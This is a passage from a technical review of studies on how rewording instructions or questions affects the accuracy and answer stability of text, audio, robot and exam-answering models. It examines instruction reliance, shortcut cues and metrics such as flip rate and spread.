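The prompts contained no solved examples. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not lose points for answering in the wrong format. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from seen to unseen wordings. The three middle columns are the BIG-bench tasks.

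| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Yes or no | Several classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

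MMLU hardly moved. The biggest drop was on the tasks with several classes, where the smaller Alpaca model went from 32.1% to 16.4%.

Two figures in the paper's text are larger than the table supports. Sun and colleagues write that unseen instructions lower performance by over five points on average, but the average in the table's overall column is 3.8, and only 4.8 without MMLU. They also give a loss of 6.9 points for the larger Flan-T5, but in the table it lost 2.2 overall and 3.4 in its worst category. The table is safer to rely on, because the appendix's results for individual tasks average to nearly the same numbers. In the abstract published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024, Sun and colleagues give no figure and write only that new wordings consistently degrade performance, "sometimes substantially so".

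### A few tasks carry most of the loss

The overall column weights the four categories equally, although one of them, MMLU, has 57 subjects and another has two tasks. A sharp drop on a single task can therefore account for most of a model's overall loss of accuracy.

This happened to both Alpaca models. In VitaminC, the model must decide whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The smaller Alpaca's accuracy on this task fell from 51.4% to 18.1%, which accounts for 4.2 of its 5.6 points of overall loss. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so the new wordings must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. The same model improved slightly on language identification, the other task with several classes.

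T0++ had a similarly large drop on Winowhy, which asks whether a given reason explains what a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 60.9%, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.8 points it lost overall. None of the other models averaged above 77% on Winowhy. T0++'s training data may have contained a very similar task in the seen format, though that is a guess.

The larger Flan-T5 had no such collapse. Its average accuracy was lower with unseen wordings on ten of the 14 BIG-bench tasks and higher on four. The spread between wordings changed more. On a task about describing computer code, average accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.9%, while the standard deviation across wordings rose from 1.7 to 22.2 points. If eight of the ten new wordings had worked as well as the seen ones and the other two had scored about 30%, they would have produced almost exactly this average and spread. In that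 case, most users could write their own instruction without losing accuracy, but a few would lose more than 50 points.

The comparison between seen and unseen wordings is also flawed because the two differ in how specific they are. The seen wordings are general and would suit any task of their type, while the students wrote each BIG-bench instruction for one particular task. MMLU is the exception, because Sun and colleagues asked for general question-answering instructions there, and four of the five models lost less than a point on it.

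The BIG-bench losses still matter, because a specific instruction contains more information about the task, and a model that could use that information should have done better with it. But the losses don't cleanly measure how much paraphrasing an instruction lowers accuracy.

### Distance inside the model, and model size

Sun and colleagues explain the MMLU result differently. They suspected that the new MMLU instructions were closer to those used in training. To check, they took the larger Flan-T5's internal representation (the numbers in its second-to-last layer) as it produced the first token of its answer, and measured how far this was from the representation under the nearest seen wording. The average distance was 19.8 for MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 for BIG-bench question answering, where it fell by 3.4 points. The other two categories were in between on both measures.

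That ordering is neat, but it rests on only four points. When the researchers plotted the loss against the distance more finely, they found a weak relationship with a p-value of 0.08. If distance had no effect, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The distance explanation is also hard to separate from the one about general and specific instructions, because two general instructions tend to be close to each other anyway.

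Larger models were not more robust, at least up to 11 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on five sizes of Flan-T5. If one averages their appendix in the same way as the table above, the results are:

| Parameters | Change with unseen wordings |
|---|---|
| 80 million | +1.2 |
| 250 million | −0.5 |
| 780 million | −6.2 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 |
| 11 billion | −2.2 |

The smallest model could not lose much accuracy because it was close to guessing on many tasks. The 780-million-parameter model's loss again comes mostly from VitaminC, where its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 36.4%. Without that task, the three largest models lose about 2.5, 4 and 3 points, so their losses show no trend with size, despite the apparent improvement in the last three rows. Sun and colleagues caution that models of 175 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

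### Examples in the prompt

A year earlier, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*. They used T5 models trained on 1,462 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection that describes each task in a short paragraph. Three graduate students wrote new descriptions for 23 test tasks, and two checkers sent back any that were wrong or too similar to the originals.

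When each prompt also contained two solved examples of the task, the new descriptions made little difference. Averaged over 12 task categories, scores fell by 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 11-billion-parameter model. Results varied more by category, from a loss of 5.4 points on classifying dialogue acts to a gain of 7.9 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

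The test tasks were absent from training, though, so the models had never seen the original descriptions either. The experiment therefore compares one unseen wording with three others, not seen wordings with unseen ones. It shows that the dataset's own description had no great advantage over a student's.

Gu and colleagues attribute this stability to the examples, but they tested the students' paraphrases only with examples present. Their evidence that examples matter comes from deliberately damaged instructions. When they deleted common words such as "the" and "you", the smaller model's accuracy on dialogue acts fell from 43.2% to 28.7% without examples, and from 57.0% to 49.9% with them. When they scrambled the order of all the words, it fell to 7.8% without examples and to 49.7% with them. An example shows both the task and the form of the answer, so the model relies less on the instruction.

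The models were also tested on 24 tasks with short prompts and no examples. Most scores were poor and varied more from prompt to prompt. Paraphrasing alone can't explain these results, because many of the tasks were of a new kind, such as adding two numbers or finding the first letter of a word, and the prompts averaged under 11 words, while the training descriptions had been paragraphs.

Sun and colleagues tested the same idea by adding one example to each prompt, and concluded that it made the models slightly less sensitive. The results in their appendix give little support even to this modest claim for the largest Flan-T5. On the tasks they ran both ways, its overall loss was about 2.1 points without the example and 2.4 with it. One example may be too few, and they always used the first item in the dataset, which might illustrate the task poorly.

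### The same inputs in two formats

Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* that earlier studies had not kept the input examples the same for seen and unseen tasks, so they presented the same sentences in two ways. The task was relation extraction, or working out how two names in a sentence are connected, such as whether a person works for an organisation.

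In the "unseen" version, the model chose from labels such as "per:employee_of". In the "seen" version, the same choice became a multiple-choice question with ordinary sentences as options, because all six models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, the larger Flan-T5 had an F1 score of 66.8 in the question format and 49.8 in the label format. Scores were lower in the label format for 18 of the 24 model-dataset combinations and higher for the other six.

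The prompts have the same inputs but differ in almost every other way. A plain sentence is easier to match to a text than a label like "per:employee_of", whether or not the instruction is familiar. The 17-point drop therefore comes from changing the format, and perhaps from using cryptic labels.

The study also tests paraphrase properly, using four wordings within each format. The standard deviation across these wordings was between 0.1 and 4.1 points, while formats differed by up to 24.2 points. Ni and colleagues emphasize that Flan-T5 and T0++ varied more across wordings in the unfamiliar format, which was true on all four datasets. Even in that format, changing the wording mattered much less than changing the format.

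### Audio models that knew the task

UniverSLU's accuracy held up on three tasks that were in its training data, but training on a task does not guarantee this. SALMONN, the model that Arora and colleagues had used for comparison, did not stay as accurate on tasks it had been trained on. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AHAMask*, tested it on seven such tasks. They started with one general instruction per task and varied its punctuation, capitalization, length and phrasing. SALMONN generated its answers without randomness, so every difference in the results came from the instruction.

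Some of the differences were large. With the general instruction, SALMONN got 2.1% of words wrong when transcribing clear speech. Putting the same instruction in capital letters raised the error rate to 12%, about the same as giving no instruction, because the model began to repeat itself or write out sounds instead of words. The model identified speakers' gender with 96.8% accuracy under the general instruction, but when Guo and colleagues added "Male or Female" to the prompt, it answered "Male" almost every time. Option lists had helped UniverSLU, but that model had been trained on prompts that contained them.

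Longer and more complicated instructions usually made SALMONN perform worse too. Its performance varied less on translation and on checking whether two clips had the same speaker. So training on a task does not by itself make a model robust to new instructions for it, and one model can be much more sensitive on some tasks than on others.

*ISA-Bench*, the benchmark of nine audio-language models, covers more systems but is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the instructions for five tasks, including emotion recognition on IEMOCAP. Some rewrites were simpler or more complex, and others contained grammatical or spelling errors. No model was best in every case.

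The difficulty is that Li and colleagues score any answer in the wrong format as if the model had given no answer, and an emotion answer must be a single word. If a model recognised 74% of emotions correctly but added an extra word to one answer in ten, it would score about 67%, even though it understood the recordings just as well.

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most changes to the task description but failed when the instruction required JSON, a standard format for structured data. Fixing only its JSON answers would raise its summary score to 80 out of 100.

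The summary scores also exaggerate the shortfall. Each score is the area of a radar plot, a chart with one spoke per type of variation, and the area grows with the square of the spokes' length. Li and colleagues note that even the best models fill only about half of the maximum area, but a model that reached 71% of the maximum on every spoke would fill half. Gemini's score of 80 corresponds to about 89% on each spoke.

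### Stable labels and broken formats

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) avoided this mixture by measuring the two things separately. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object with the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. The researchers wrote one base prompt and three paraphrases with the same requirements, and ran each prompt three times.

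Seven of the eight models gave the same category under a paraphrase as under the base prompt for 83% to 96% of articles. Some of the changes may not be due to the paraphrase, because the models chose their words partly at random and could give different answers to the same prompt. Across three runs of the base prompt, the same seven models gave the same category every time for 88% to 98% of articles.

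Falcon3 shows no sign of a paraphrase effect on this measure. Its agreement was 95% to 96% across wordings and 94% across three identical runs. Agreement fell two to four points below the identical-run baseline for Qwen2.5, and five points below it for Llama 3 with its worst paraphrase. The comparison slightly understates the effect of paraphrasing, because three runs are less likely to agree than two. The eighth model, Olmo-3, gave consistent answers on only 34% of articles even when the prompt did not change, so wording can't be the main cause of its low agreement across paraphrases.

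The output format was far less stable than the choice of category. Qwen2.5 produced readable JSON 99% of the time with the base prompt and 31% of the time with two of the paraphrases. Llama 3 fell from 95% to 15% with one of them. Mistral and Hermes stayed above 95% with every prompt. An evaluation that counted unreadable JSON as a wrong answer would have shown a very large drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5, even though it still chose the same category more than 94% of the time.

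Maiti and Chowdhury chose news classification to isolate the effect of phrasing, because the task is easy and the prompt names all four categories. Harder judgements may be less stable when the prompt is reworded.

### Questions about X-rays

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases of them. The paraphrases reword the question itself rather than a general description of the task, so "Is there a pneumothorax?" might become "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changed from yes to no or the reverse, ranged from 3% to 37% across models and datasets.

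Some kinds of paraphrase changed answers much more often than others. Swapping in a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, rearranging the sentence changed 10% to 15%, and changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25% to 35%. A radiologist might reasonably answer those last two questions differently, since an image can show a faint sign of a disease the patient doesn't have. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to check that each pair was equivalent, and a second model agreed with it on 91.6% of a sample of 500. Some of the changed answers may still be correct because the paraphrase asked a different question.

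Two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 19.3% and 22.8% of their answers on the American part of the data. But Sadanandan and Behzadan tested them only on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models, so the two models' rates on the full set would probably be lower.

It is also unclear what the main figures count. The text counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, but the main table's heading describes the rates as per paraphrase. These two rates can differ greatly. If each paraphrase had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, a question with three or four paraphrases would flip about 22% of the time.

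*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) includes a control experiment with a larger and more recent model. Models judged the risks to a person or animal and to an object, then decided which to deal with first. In one condition, the researchers paraphrased the model's judgements before asking for its decision. Qwen3.5-27B chose the side in greater danger in 39.8% of responses with the original text and 38.8% with the paraphrase, a difference of four responses out of 384, which is not a reliable change. Another model, dots3-note-prev, fell from 97.1% to 91.4%. This is only indirect evidence about paraphrased instructions, because the instruction itself stayed the same.

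### Why UniverSLU's accuracy held up

The results for UniverSLU and for Sun and colleagues' models can both be right, because the experiments differ in at least four ways.

| Experiment | Who wrote the test wordings | Tasks in the training data | Comparison | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniverSLU | the chatbot that wrote the training wordings | yes, all three | matched paraphrases | 0 to −0.4 |
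| Text models on MMLU | graduate students | similar ones | general wordings on both sides | +0.2 to −2.2 |
| Text models on BIG-bench | graduate students | similar ones | general against specific | +0.7 to −15.7 |
| T5 with two examples | graduate students | similar ones | unseen against unseen | −0.6 and −0.8 on average |

The most obvious difference is where the wordings came from. Arora and colleagues used a single chatbot, whereas the graduate students each had their own habits, and their instructions varied far more in how well they worked. But on MMLU, using independent writers made almost no difference to most models, so the source can't be the whole explanation.

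Training on the tested tasks probably helped UniverSLU. It had already learned to classify a recording as one of four emotions, so it only had to recognise that a new instruction called for this. Flan-T5 had to infer an unfamiliar task from the instruction. SALMONN's trouble with capital letters shows that UniverSLU's advantage has limits. Arora and colleagues' test wordings were short and conventionally written, like the training ones, so they did not test UniverSLU near those limits.

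The number of tasks a model has to tell apart also matters. In the wording experiment, UniverSLU had learned three, so a new instruction only had to resemble the right one more than the other two. Gu and colleagues' models had trained on 1,462 tasks, many of them closely related. A small misreading of an instruction is much more likely to matter with over a thousand possible tasks than with three. Arora and colleagues' flat scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model with many similar tasks would respond to the same kind of rewording.

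UniverSLU's comparison is better matched than most of the others. Its seen and unseen wordings are equally general, and the option list has the same format in both. In the other comparisons, large losses tend to occur when something besides the wording also changes, such as from general to specific instructions in BIG-bench or from sentences to labels in relation extraction. Where only the wording changed, the average loss was usually small, although individual wordings sometimes failed badly.

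UniverSLU's emotion test could also have missed a small loss. With 1,241 clips and an accuracy of about 74%, the margin of error on the difference between two independent tests would be about 3.5 points. The true margin is smaller because both conditions used the same clips, but calculating it would require the individual answers. The test may not distinguish a loss of one or two points, as in several of the text models, from the 0.4 points Arora and colleagues measured.

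The MMLU comparison is the closest text equivalent to UniverSLU's, and it suggests that a matched paraphrase typically lowers accuracy by about a point or less. But MMLU's four lettered answers, like UniverSLU's option lists, make the task fairly clear even without an instruction, which may be why the wording had little effect in either test.

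## Understanding an instruction or ignoring it

The third premise behind the UniverSLU result is that the model reads the task description. A model that ignored it and always named the speaker's emotion would look just as robust in a test with only emotion clips and paraphrases of the emotion instruction, but it would also name the emotion when told to "Decode vocal orders".

*Instruction reliance* is the degree to which a model's output depends on what the instruction says. A test of robustness has to check for it, so it needs two comparisons. Write f(x, I) for the model's answer to recording x under instruction I. If I′ is a paraphrase of I, then f(x, I′) should equal f(x, I). If J describes a different task, with a different right answer for the same recording, then f(x, J) should differ from f(x, I). Together, the comparisons have four possible outcomes:

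| | Answer changes with the task | Answer stays the same when the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same under paraphrase | follows the instruction in any wording | ignores the instruction |
| Answer changes under paraphrase | follows the instruction in some wordings only | reacts to the wording but not to the meaning |

Arora and colleagues compared only paraphrases. Their flat scores suggest that UniverSLU belongs in the top row, but they leave the column open.

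### What else reveals the task

UniverSLU certainly uses the option list. The options were shuffled during training and the model answers with a number, so without the list it could not determine whether "angry" was 0 or 3, and it would not get 99.7% of intents right. But the list alone is enough to identify the task, since the three tasks share no options.

The recordings are a second clue to the task. Each of the three tasks had only one dataset, and single keywords, household requests and acted conversations sound quite different. A model that learned to tell them apart by sound could always identify the task without using the instruction.

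The ablation without option lists removes one of these clues. Accuracy on the emotion clips was 61.5% with seen wordings and 62.0% with unseen ones, and on the two command datasets it was at least 99% with both. Something other than a list must therefore have determined whether the model wrote an intent or a keyword for a recording. This could equally have been the instruction or the recording itself.

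The ablation also uses a different model. Without a list there are no option numbers, so this model must have learned to write out the labels instead. Even if it used the sentence, the version with lists might not, because it had an easier clue.

The 17-dataset UniverSLU is a more promising case. It learned both to classify the intent of a request and to find the names, dates and other entities in it from the same collection of recordings, SLURP. It got 86.3% of the intents right and had an F1 score of 74.8 on the entities, so it must have been identifying the task from the prompt. But the prompts differ in more than the instruction sentence, since only the intent prompts have an option list. Arora and colleagues also ran their paraphrase test only on the three-task model.

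### Three controls that would settle it

One control is to delete only the instruction. Guo and colleagues did this with SALMONN, whose prompts had no option list. Its accuracy fell from 69.7% to zero on IEMOCAP emotions and from 96.8% to zero on speakers' gender. Random guessing would do better, so SALMONN had evidently stopped naming emotions or genders. It probably transcribed the speech instead, since it still got 88% of the words right without an instruction when the task was transcription. SALMONN therefore relies heavily on its instructions and is very sensitive to their wording, which puts it in the bottom left cell of the table.

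The results of testing a model with an empty instruction can be hard to interpret. If the score stays high, the model may always ignore the instruction, or it may use the instruction when there is one and guess well when there isn't. If the score drops, the model may need the instruction, or the unfamiliar blank may have disrupted it.

Giving the model another task's instruction avoids some of this, because the prompt is still fluent and familiar. For UniverSLU, one could put "Decode vocal orders" before an emotion clip and keep the four emotions as options. A model that correctly interprets the instruction might still answer "angry", because none of the options is an order, so the test is only fair if the model could carry out the wrong instruction.

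The most informative control is to test two tasks on the same recording, changing only the instruction in the prompt. For example, the recording could be a request to turn off the lights, with the options "angry", "happy", "lights on" and "lights off". A model that uses the instruction should pick an emotion when the instruction describes emotion recognition and an intent when it describes intent classification. The experimenter would only need to count how often the model gave each kind of answer, so the recordings would not need emotion labels. A list that mixes options from two tasks would be new to UniverSLU, but the version without lists could take the same test with no options in the prompt.

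Guo and colleagues came close to this by testing SALMONN on transcription and gender recognition with the same LibriSpeech recordings. It did both tasks well when the instruction specified one of them. They then asked for both answers at once, separated by a vertical bar. SALMONN gave two-part answers 98.6% of the time when the instruction put gender first, but only 16.0% of the time when it put the transcript first. SALMONN can therefore tell these two tasks apart, but it can't reliably follow an instruction about their order.

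### Familiar instructions for the wrong task

To compare the effects of familiar wording and correct meaning, Sun and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on seven BIG-bench datasets with six kinds of instruction. The first was the training instruction for the most similar task, and the second was that instruction negated. The third was a training instruction for a completely different task that needed the same form of answer. Two more were correct but unseen in training, one written by the dataset's designers and the other by the graduate students. The last was an irrelevant sentence.

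On average, the seen instruction for the wrong task gave higher accuracy than the correct but unseen instructions. This is close to the worst outcome in the table, where a model reacts to the wording but not to the meaning. Flan-T5 seems to have used the familiar instruction mainly to tell what form the answer should take, and to have worked out the rest from the input. Webson and Pavlick had earlier found that irrelevant and misleading prompts often did not harm language models' performance.

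The result is limited because the wrong instruction still specified the right form of answer. The result is also an average over only seven datasets, and in the same study a few datasets accounted for most of the loss from unseen wordings.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. One version learned from the full task descriptions. For another, they took the meaning out of the instructions by cutting each classification task's description down to its possible answers, such as "Label: Yes. Label: No.", and deleting the descriptions of all other tasks. They tested each version with the same kind of description it was trained on. The two versions scored almost the same, whether they had learned from 10 examples per task or 800.

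The prompts also contained two solved examples, which can reveal a task just as an option list can. The experiment therefore shows that a model given examples can do a task without a description, but not that a model trained on full descriptions ignores them.

Kung and Peng's test of Alpaca is better evidence on that point, because they stripped the descriptions only at test time. They kept one solved example in the prompt. Accuracy on classification tasks fell from 45.1% to 41.7%, while the score on tasks with free-form answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8. So Alpaca used the descriptions, but removing them mattered much less when the prompt listed the possible answers, as it did for all three tasks in UniverSLU's paraphrase test.

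They also checked how much of the benefit of instruction tuning comes from learning which answers are allowed. Before tuning, T5 gave a valid label on 27% of classification items and the right label on 12.8%. After training on one example per task, it gave a valid label 97% of the time and the right label 43% of the time, about the same as the 42.6% expected from guessing randomly among the valid labels. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, so it had learned something besides the format.

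### Robots with the wrong instruction

The October 2026 robot study by Li, Tan and colleagues measured reliance and robustness separately. Its benchmark, LIBERO, has four suites of ten simulated tasks, and the policies had learned each task from one fixed instruction. The researchers set up the scene for one task, gave the policy the training instruction for another task from the same suite, and still counted success on the original task. If the policy succeeded, it had not needed the instruction. They call the part of its success that disappears the language share:

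language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

The policy OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded in 96.8% of attempts on the Spatial suite with the correct instruction and 74.4% with the wrong one, for a language share of 23%. In separate runs, the researchers replaced the correct instruction with a paraphrase. The table gives the language share and the change in success under paraphrase, in percentage points, for three policies.

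| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT: share | OpenVLA-OFT: paraphrase | Base OpenVLA: share | Base OpenVLA: paraphrase | π0.5: share | π0.5: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 23% | −1.0 | 97% | −38.0 | 27% | −1.2 |
| Object | 2% | −1.6 | 99% | −15.6 | 67% | +1.0 |
| Goal | 100% | −10.4 | 100% | −36.8 | 100% | −7.2 |
| Long | 8% | −3.0 | 100% | −19.0 | 39% | −4.0 |

The language shares suggest that OpenVLA-OFT handles paraphrases well on Spatial, Object and Long because it hardly needs the instruction there, not because it understands rewording. Each Object task has its own arrangement of groceries, which is enough to identify the item that the robot should put in the basket. All ten Goal tasks, by contrast, take place in the same scene, so only the instruction can identify the task. On Goal, all three policies scored zero with the wrong instruction and succeeded less often when the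 correct one was paraphrased.

Fei and colleagues, who built a related benchmark called LIBERO-Plus, had blanked out the instructions and concluded that such policies "degenerate into vision-action models". That is a fair description of OpenVLA-OFT on Object, but not of the same policy on Goal. Nor does the scene force a policy to ignore its instructions, since base OpenVLA relied on them almost completely in every suite. (The comparison between these two is not a clean one, because OpenVLA-OFT also has a wrist camera and data on the position of its own arm.)

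A low language share limits how much a paraphrase can lower a model's score. If a paraphrase is no worse for the policy than an instruction for the wrong task, it can't lower the score by more than the wrong instruction does, which is 1.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT on Object. The same limit could explain UniverSLU's flat scores. If its accuracy on the emotion clips were to fall only from 73.9% with the right sentence to 72% with a sentence about intents, no sensible paraphrase could lower it by more than about two points.

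A policy with a high language share can still handle paraphrases well. On Goal, paraphrasing removed 48% of base OpenVLA's instruction-dependent success, but only 10% of OpenVLA-OFT's and 7% of π0.5's. On Object, π0.5 had a language share of 67% and no measurable loss. The OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 results best support a claim of robustness, because these policies needed the instruction and still handled most new wordings of it.

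The language share is an upper limit on reliance, since a wrong instruction can mislead a policy as well as deprive it of information. It is hardest to interpret for Long, where none of the wrong instructions could be carried out in the scene. A policy that read its instruction there might have been unable to follow it and done the usual task instead. On Object, four of the ten wrong instructions named an item that wasn't in the scene, but leaving those out hardly changed the results.

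The disputed paraphrases, which one team member had judged to change the task, provide a rough check on whether the policies respond to meaning. If the policies do, these paraphrases should reduce success on the original task more than the others, and on Goal they did. Base OpenVLA's success fell by 55.8 points with the disputed paraphrases and 31.8 with the rest. OpenVLA-OFT's fell by 17.3 and 8.6 points, respectively.

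This kind of check matters most after an attempt to make a model more robust, because a model can become insensitive to paraphrasing by ignoring the instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues repeated the wrong-instruction test on a version of base OpenVLA that they had trained on paraphrases of the Spatial instructions. It succeeded 2.8% of the time with the wrong instruction, against 2.4% before that training, so it still relied on the instruction. But it may have become too tolerant of small changes in meaning, since the disputed paraphrases no longer hurt its performance much. Only one person had judged those paraphrases, so the researchers could not tell whether the policy was failing to respond to real differences in meaning or that person had misjudged them.

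### Right answers without the question

In UniverSLU, the options can reveal the task but not the answer. Every emotion clip has the same four emotions as options, so someone who had not heard the clip could only guess. In multiple-choice exams, by contrast, each question has its own options, and the right one may stand out.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. The four options for one question, about what a child under 14 may do independently, include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the Civil Code, so a model that knows the code can prefer it without seeing the question.

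With the questions hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 1,419 questions right under all eight random option orders that Ovcharov tried, while guessing would produce less than one such question on average. Shuffling the options therefore did not reveal that the model could answer these questions without seeing them, and they would have looked like its most reliable successes.

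Another difficulty with a simple shuffle test is that a model may favour one place in the list. To separate this preference from recognition of the right answer, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four places in turn, on 400 questions. If a model ignores the content of the options and picks place j with probability qⱼ, its accuracy when the right answer is in place j is also qⱼ. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the four accuracies do too, however strongly the model prefers one place. Any excess over 1 has to come from the content of the options.

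With the question hidden, the accuracies for the four answer positions added up to 1.09 for Amazon's Nova Pro, which is within the range of chance. The totals were 1.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was right about half the time wherever the correct answer was placed, so it counts as robust to reordering by the usual standard, even though it could not see the questions.

Ovcharov dropped the questions that Haiku could usually answer blind, which left 8,128. Haiku's accuracy on these was 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% right without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no sign that GPT-5.6 or the other strong models had memorised the exam, although the questions had been public since 2024. On LEXam, a set of law exams whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", hiding the question reduced accuracy to chance.

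GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of a sample of the remaining questions correctly when it could see them, so these results don't mean that it ignores a question it is shown. But a researcher who reworded the questions and saw little change would not know how many of the answers had depended on the questions.

### When a shortcut is good enough

One could object that there is nothing wrong with using whatever clues are available. A person given a recording and a form with boxes for "angry", "happy", "sad" and "neutral" would probably not study the heading either. Arora and colleagues also treat the option list as part of the instruction, so a model that gets the task from the list is following the instruction, just not the part that the paraphrase test changed.

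This is a good defence of UniverSLU as a tool for its three tasks. If the list always identifies the same task as the sentence, a model that ignores the sentence makes no extra mistakes and can't be confused by odd phrasing, so its stability benefits the user.

The defence fails once the instruction contains information that the other clues do not. For example, a user might ask how a caller feels, and then how the caller says her mother feels. The recording and the four options would be the same for both questions, so a model that relied on those alone would give the same answer twice. The more tasks a model has, the more often their options or recordings will overlap.

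The failure is worse when the clues conflict with the user's instruction. OpenVLA-OFT had learned to fetch one particular item in each Object scene. When Li, Tan and colleagues told it to fetch a different item in the same scene, it put the usual one in the basket 96% of the time.

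## Stable scores and stable answers

UniverSLU got 73.9% of the emotion clips right with seen wordings and 73.5% with unseen ones. The fourth premise of the robustness claim is that the model's answers to individual clips also hardly changed, but this can't be determined from accuracy scores.

### Ten clips and two wordings

Suppose a model classifies ten clips twice, with a different wording of the instruction each time.

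| Clip | Right answer | Answer with first wording | Answer with second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| 2 | angry | angry | angry |
| 3 | sad | sad | sad |
| 4 | happy | happy | happy |
| 5 | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| 6 | angry | angry | neutral |
| 7 | sad | sad | neutral |
| 8 | happy | neutral | happy |
| 9 | neutral | sad | neutral |
| 10 | angry | happy | sad |

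Accuracy is 70% with both wordings, but the model changed its answer on half of the clips. With the second wording, its answers to clips 6 and 7 went from right to wrong, its answers to clips 8 and 9 went from wrong to right, and its answer to clip 10 changed from one wrong answer to another.

In general, let b be the number of items that are right only with the first wording, c the number that are right only with the second, and w the number with two different wrong answers. With N items,

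change in accuracy = (c − b) / N

share of changed answers = (b + c + w) / N

The score stays level whenever gains and losses balance, however many of them there are.

Real models can also keep a stable score while their results on individual questions change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 text models reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions. The researchers also compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% by either method, but the two results disagreed on 9.7% of the problems.

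The largest mismatch at equal accuracy was 23.1%, for a small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Mismatches include cases where a model answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another, because answers on the factual benchmarks were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". An even smaller Qwen model got 0.0% of another factual benchmark right by either method but still had a mismatch rate of 9.1%, which must consist almost entirely of such cases. A change from one wrong answer to another is not counted, since both are graded "incorrect".

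### Flip rate, spread and standard deviation

Three measures of instability are common. Suppose a model answers the same items under K prompts, with accuracy A₁ under the first, A₂ under the second, and so on.

- The flip rate is the share of items for which the model does not choose the same answer under all K prompts.
- The spread is the accuracy of the best prompt minus the accuracy of the worst.
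- The standard deviation is √(Σ(Aₖ − Ā)² / K), where Ā is the average accuracy.

In the ten-clip example, the flip rate is 50%, but the spread and the standard deviation are both zero. The last two use only the scores, so they cannot detect changes in answers that cancel out.

If nine wordings of an instruction score 74% and a tenth scores 34%, the spread between the best and worst is 40 points and the standard deviation is 12. The standard deviation understates the problem for someone who uses the tenth wording, while the spread doesn't show that the other nine work equally well. Adding prompts can also widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over two prompts is not comparable with a spread over twelve.

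The flip rate depends on the number of prompts in the same way. It counts an item the same whether one answer in twelve differs or half of them do. It also does not measure quality, since a model that answers "neutral" to every clip has a flip rate of zero.

When the options are reordered, the flip rate has to count changes in the content of the chosen option, not its label, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026) explain in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. If A stands for a different option in each order, a model that always answers A has changed its answer each time. For UniverSLU, answering 2 under two different orders would usually be a flip, and changing from 2 to 0 might not be, since both numbers could stand for the same option.

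Averaging over pairs of prompts can show how often answers change, not just whether they ever do. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate, for each item, the share of prompt pairs in which the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs. An item that is wrong under one prompt has 11 mixed pairs and scores 0.17, while an item that is right under half the prompts has 36 and scores 0.55. The model's score is the average over all items, and they generally consider a value below 0.1 highly robust. This measure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

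Faghih and colleagues also measure two kinds of accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording and the share it gets right under at least one. They call the first "reliable capability" and interpret the second as an estimate of what the model knows but can't always retrieve. The first is useful to anyone who needs dependable answers. The second overstates what a model knows on multiple-choice questions, because five independent random guesses among four options have a 76% chance of including the right answer. Lucky guesses matter less in their study because its questions were open-ended.

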